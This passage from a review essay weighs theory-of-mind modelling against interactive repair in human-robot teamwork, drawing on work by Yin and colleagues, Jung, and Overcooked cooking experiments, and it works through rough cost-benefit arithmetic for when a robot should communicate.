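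GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the experiment needs repeating with current models. A stronger model would probably write better descriptions, but it might benefit less from them, just as the strongest models in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* gained little from a list of the agents' beliefs.

### Is mind-reading the wrong goal?

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop trying to raise AI systems' scores on theory-of-mind tests and instead study how people and AI systems adapt to each other while working together, and how a system changes what people do. Most such tests use short, fixed stories that the system reads as an outsider, and about three quarters of the measures cover only beliefs. High scores also don't guarantee good judgement. In one study the paper cites, GPT-4 correctly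 answered about 90% of questions about characters' mental states, but only about 50% of questions about what the characters would do and 15% of questions that asked it to judge their behaviour.

That would be a better guide to whether a robot is a good teammate. But Yin and colleagues go too far when they cite the burger experiment as a sign that pretending AI has theory of mind might hinder collaboration. In that experiment, two-way messages lowered scores, but theory of mind did not lower them significantly, and in three of the four groups the average was slightly higher with it. Studying only the team's results would also make failures hard to fix. If a person and a robot collide in a doorway during a search, a designer needs to know which one misjudged the other's plan, which requires measuring what each expected.

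In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) raises a more fundamental objection. He thinks roboticists wrongly assume that behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden mental states that cause it, that understanding someone means inferring those states, and that an onlooker has all the information needed to infer them. He draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people make sense to each other as they interact. On this view, a raised hand could mean several things, and it becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one.

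Suppose a person and a robot reach a doorway at the same moment. The robot slows down, she speeds up, and she goes first. She may not have intended to go first until she saw the robot slow down. If so, a robot that stopped to infer her intention would have been trying to infer one she hadn't formed yet.

Jung therefore wants robots to learn how to keep an interaction going and repair it when it goes wrong. Such a robot would respond to its partner continuously instead of observing, inferring and then acting. It would also use each of its actions to find out how its partner responds. For example, it could edge towards the door to see whether she lets it through, and back off if she keeps walking.

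His paper contains no experiment, but some of what the burger cooks said supports him. They relied on the agent's actions more than its messages, and tended to feel understood when it fitted in with what they were doing. Others, however, developed a theory of mind through the interaction. They reasoned about how the agent interpreted their actions, for instance that it was cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce.

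Two of his examples of coordination without mind-reading are also less clear than they seem. He describes large language models as merely predicting a plausible next action, but Yin and colleagues cite research that found representations of different agents' beliefs inside such models. His other example is a self-driving car, developed by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, that takes account of how its own movements affect other drivers. The car predicts their reactions using a reward function learned from human driving, which comes close to ascribing desires to them.

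Jung credits theory of mind with major advances and says he doesn't want to dismiss it. But he argues that it covers only some social situations, so robots that depend on it will plateau. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which situations need theory of mind.

Repair works well when mistakes do little harm and partners can respond at once, as in the doorway, where a misunderstanding wastes a few seconds. It works badly when the first mistake could be fatal, as with the searcher who doesn't know that a floor is weak. The interaction will seem fine until she falls through, so the robot has to consider what she believes before then.

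Delay causes a similar problem. A robot on another floor with a poor radio link can't adjust to her moment by moment, so it has to predict what she will do. It also needs some idea of her reasons when she does something unexpected. If she suddenly leaves the building because the stairs are blocked, the robot should look for another way up, but it may not need to if she left because she had given up. If it can't contact her, it has to infer the more likely reason from what she knew and wanted.

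A robot could use both approaches. It and a person could quickly adjust to each other at a doorway, and it could model her beliefs when there is a danger she may not know about. Either approach is compatible with Kulić and colleagues' point that teams have to keep restoring their alignment as conditions change.

### When alignment is worth the effort

The experiments differ in what teammates could see, what communication cost them and how long they worked together.

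| Study | What teammates could see | Cost of communicating | Time together | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervits and colleagues | Only part of the spacecraft at a time | None between robots with a shared memory | One game of 5 to 17 minutes | Better with a shared memory |
| Bhat and Shi | The person saw most of what she needed to decide | Low, as advice appeared on the screen | 40 sites with each version | No significant change |
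| Zhang and colleagues | Everything | High, as people had to click or read while cooking | Three short games with each version | No significant change from theory of mind, but worse with two-way messages |

Modelling a teammate should help most when teammates can't see the same things. Results from two versions of the game Overcooked support this. In the burger kitchen, where both cooks saw everything, the agent's theory of mind didn't measurably improve the score. When the cooks worked in separate rooms, the GOMA robot, which also modelled its partner, did better than a silent one. The comparison is rough because GOMA's partner in that game was simulated and the programs were very different.

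Even useful information may not be worth the interruption. Suppose a message takes four seconds of a person's attention and saves her 30 if the information is new to her. If she can see the robot and already knows the information nine times out of ten, the message saves her three seconds on average, which is less than it takes, so the robot should stay silent. If she is on another floor and would otherwise miss the information half the time, the message saves her 15 seconds on average, so the robot should send it.

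How long a team will work together affects what is worth learning. A rescue team that has just met has little time to learn each member's habits, so a robot with a good general estimate of what rescuers want may do nearly as well as one that tries to learn their individual values. Over many jobs, a permanent team can recover the time it spends learning. If it takes two minutes to teach someone that the robot always finishes a scan before answering the radio, and knowing this saves her ten seconds per search, she recovers the two minutes after 12 searches. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure such a benefit.
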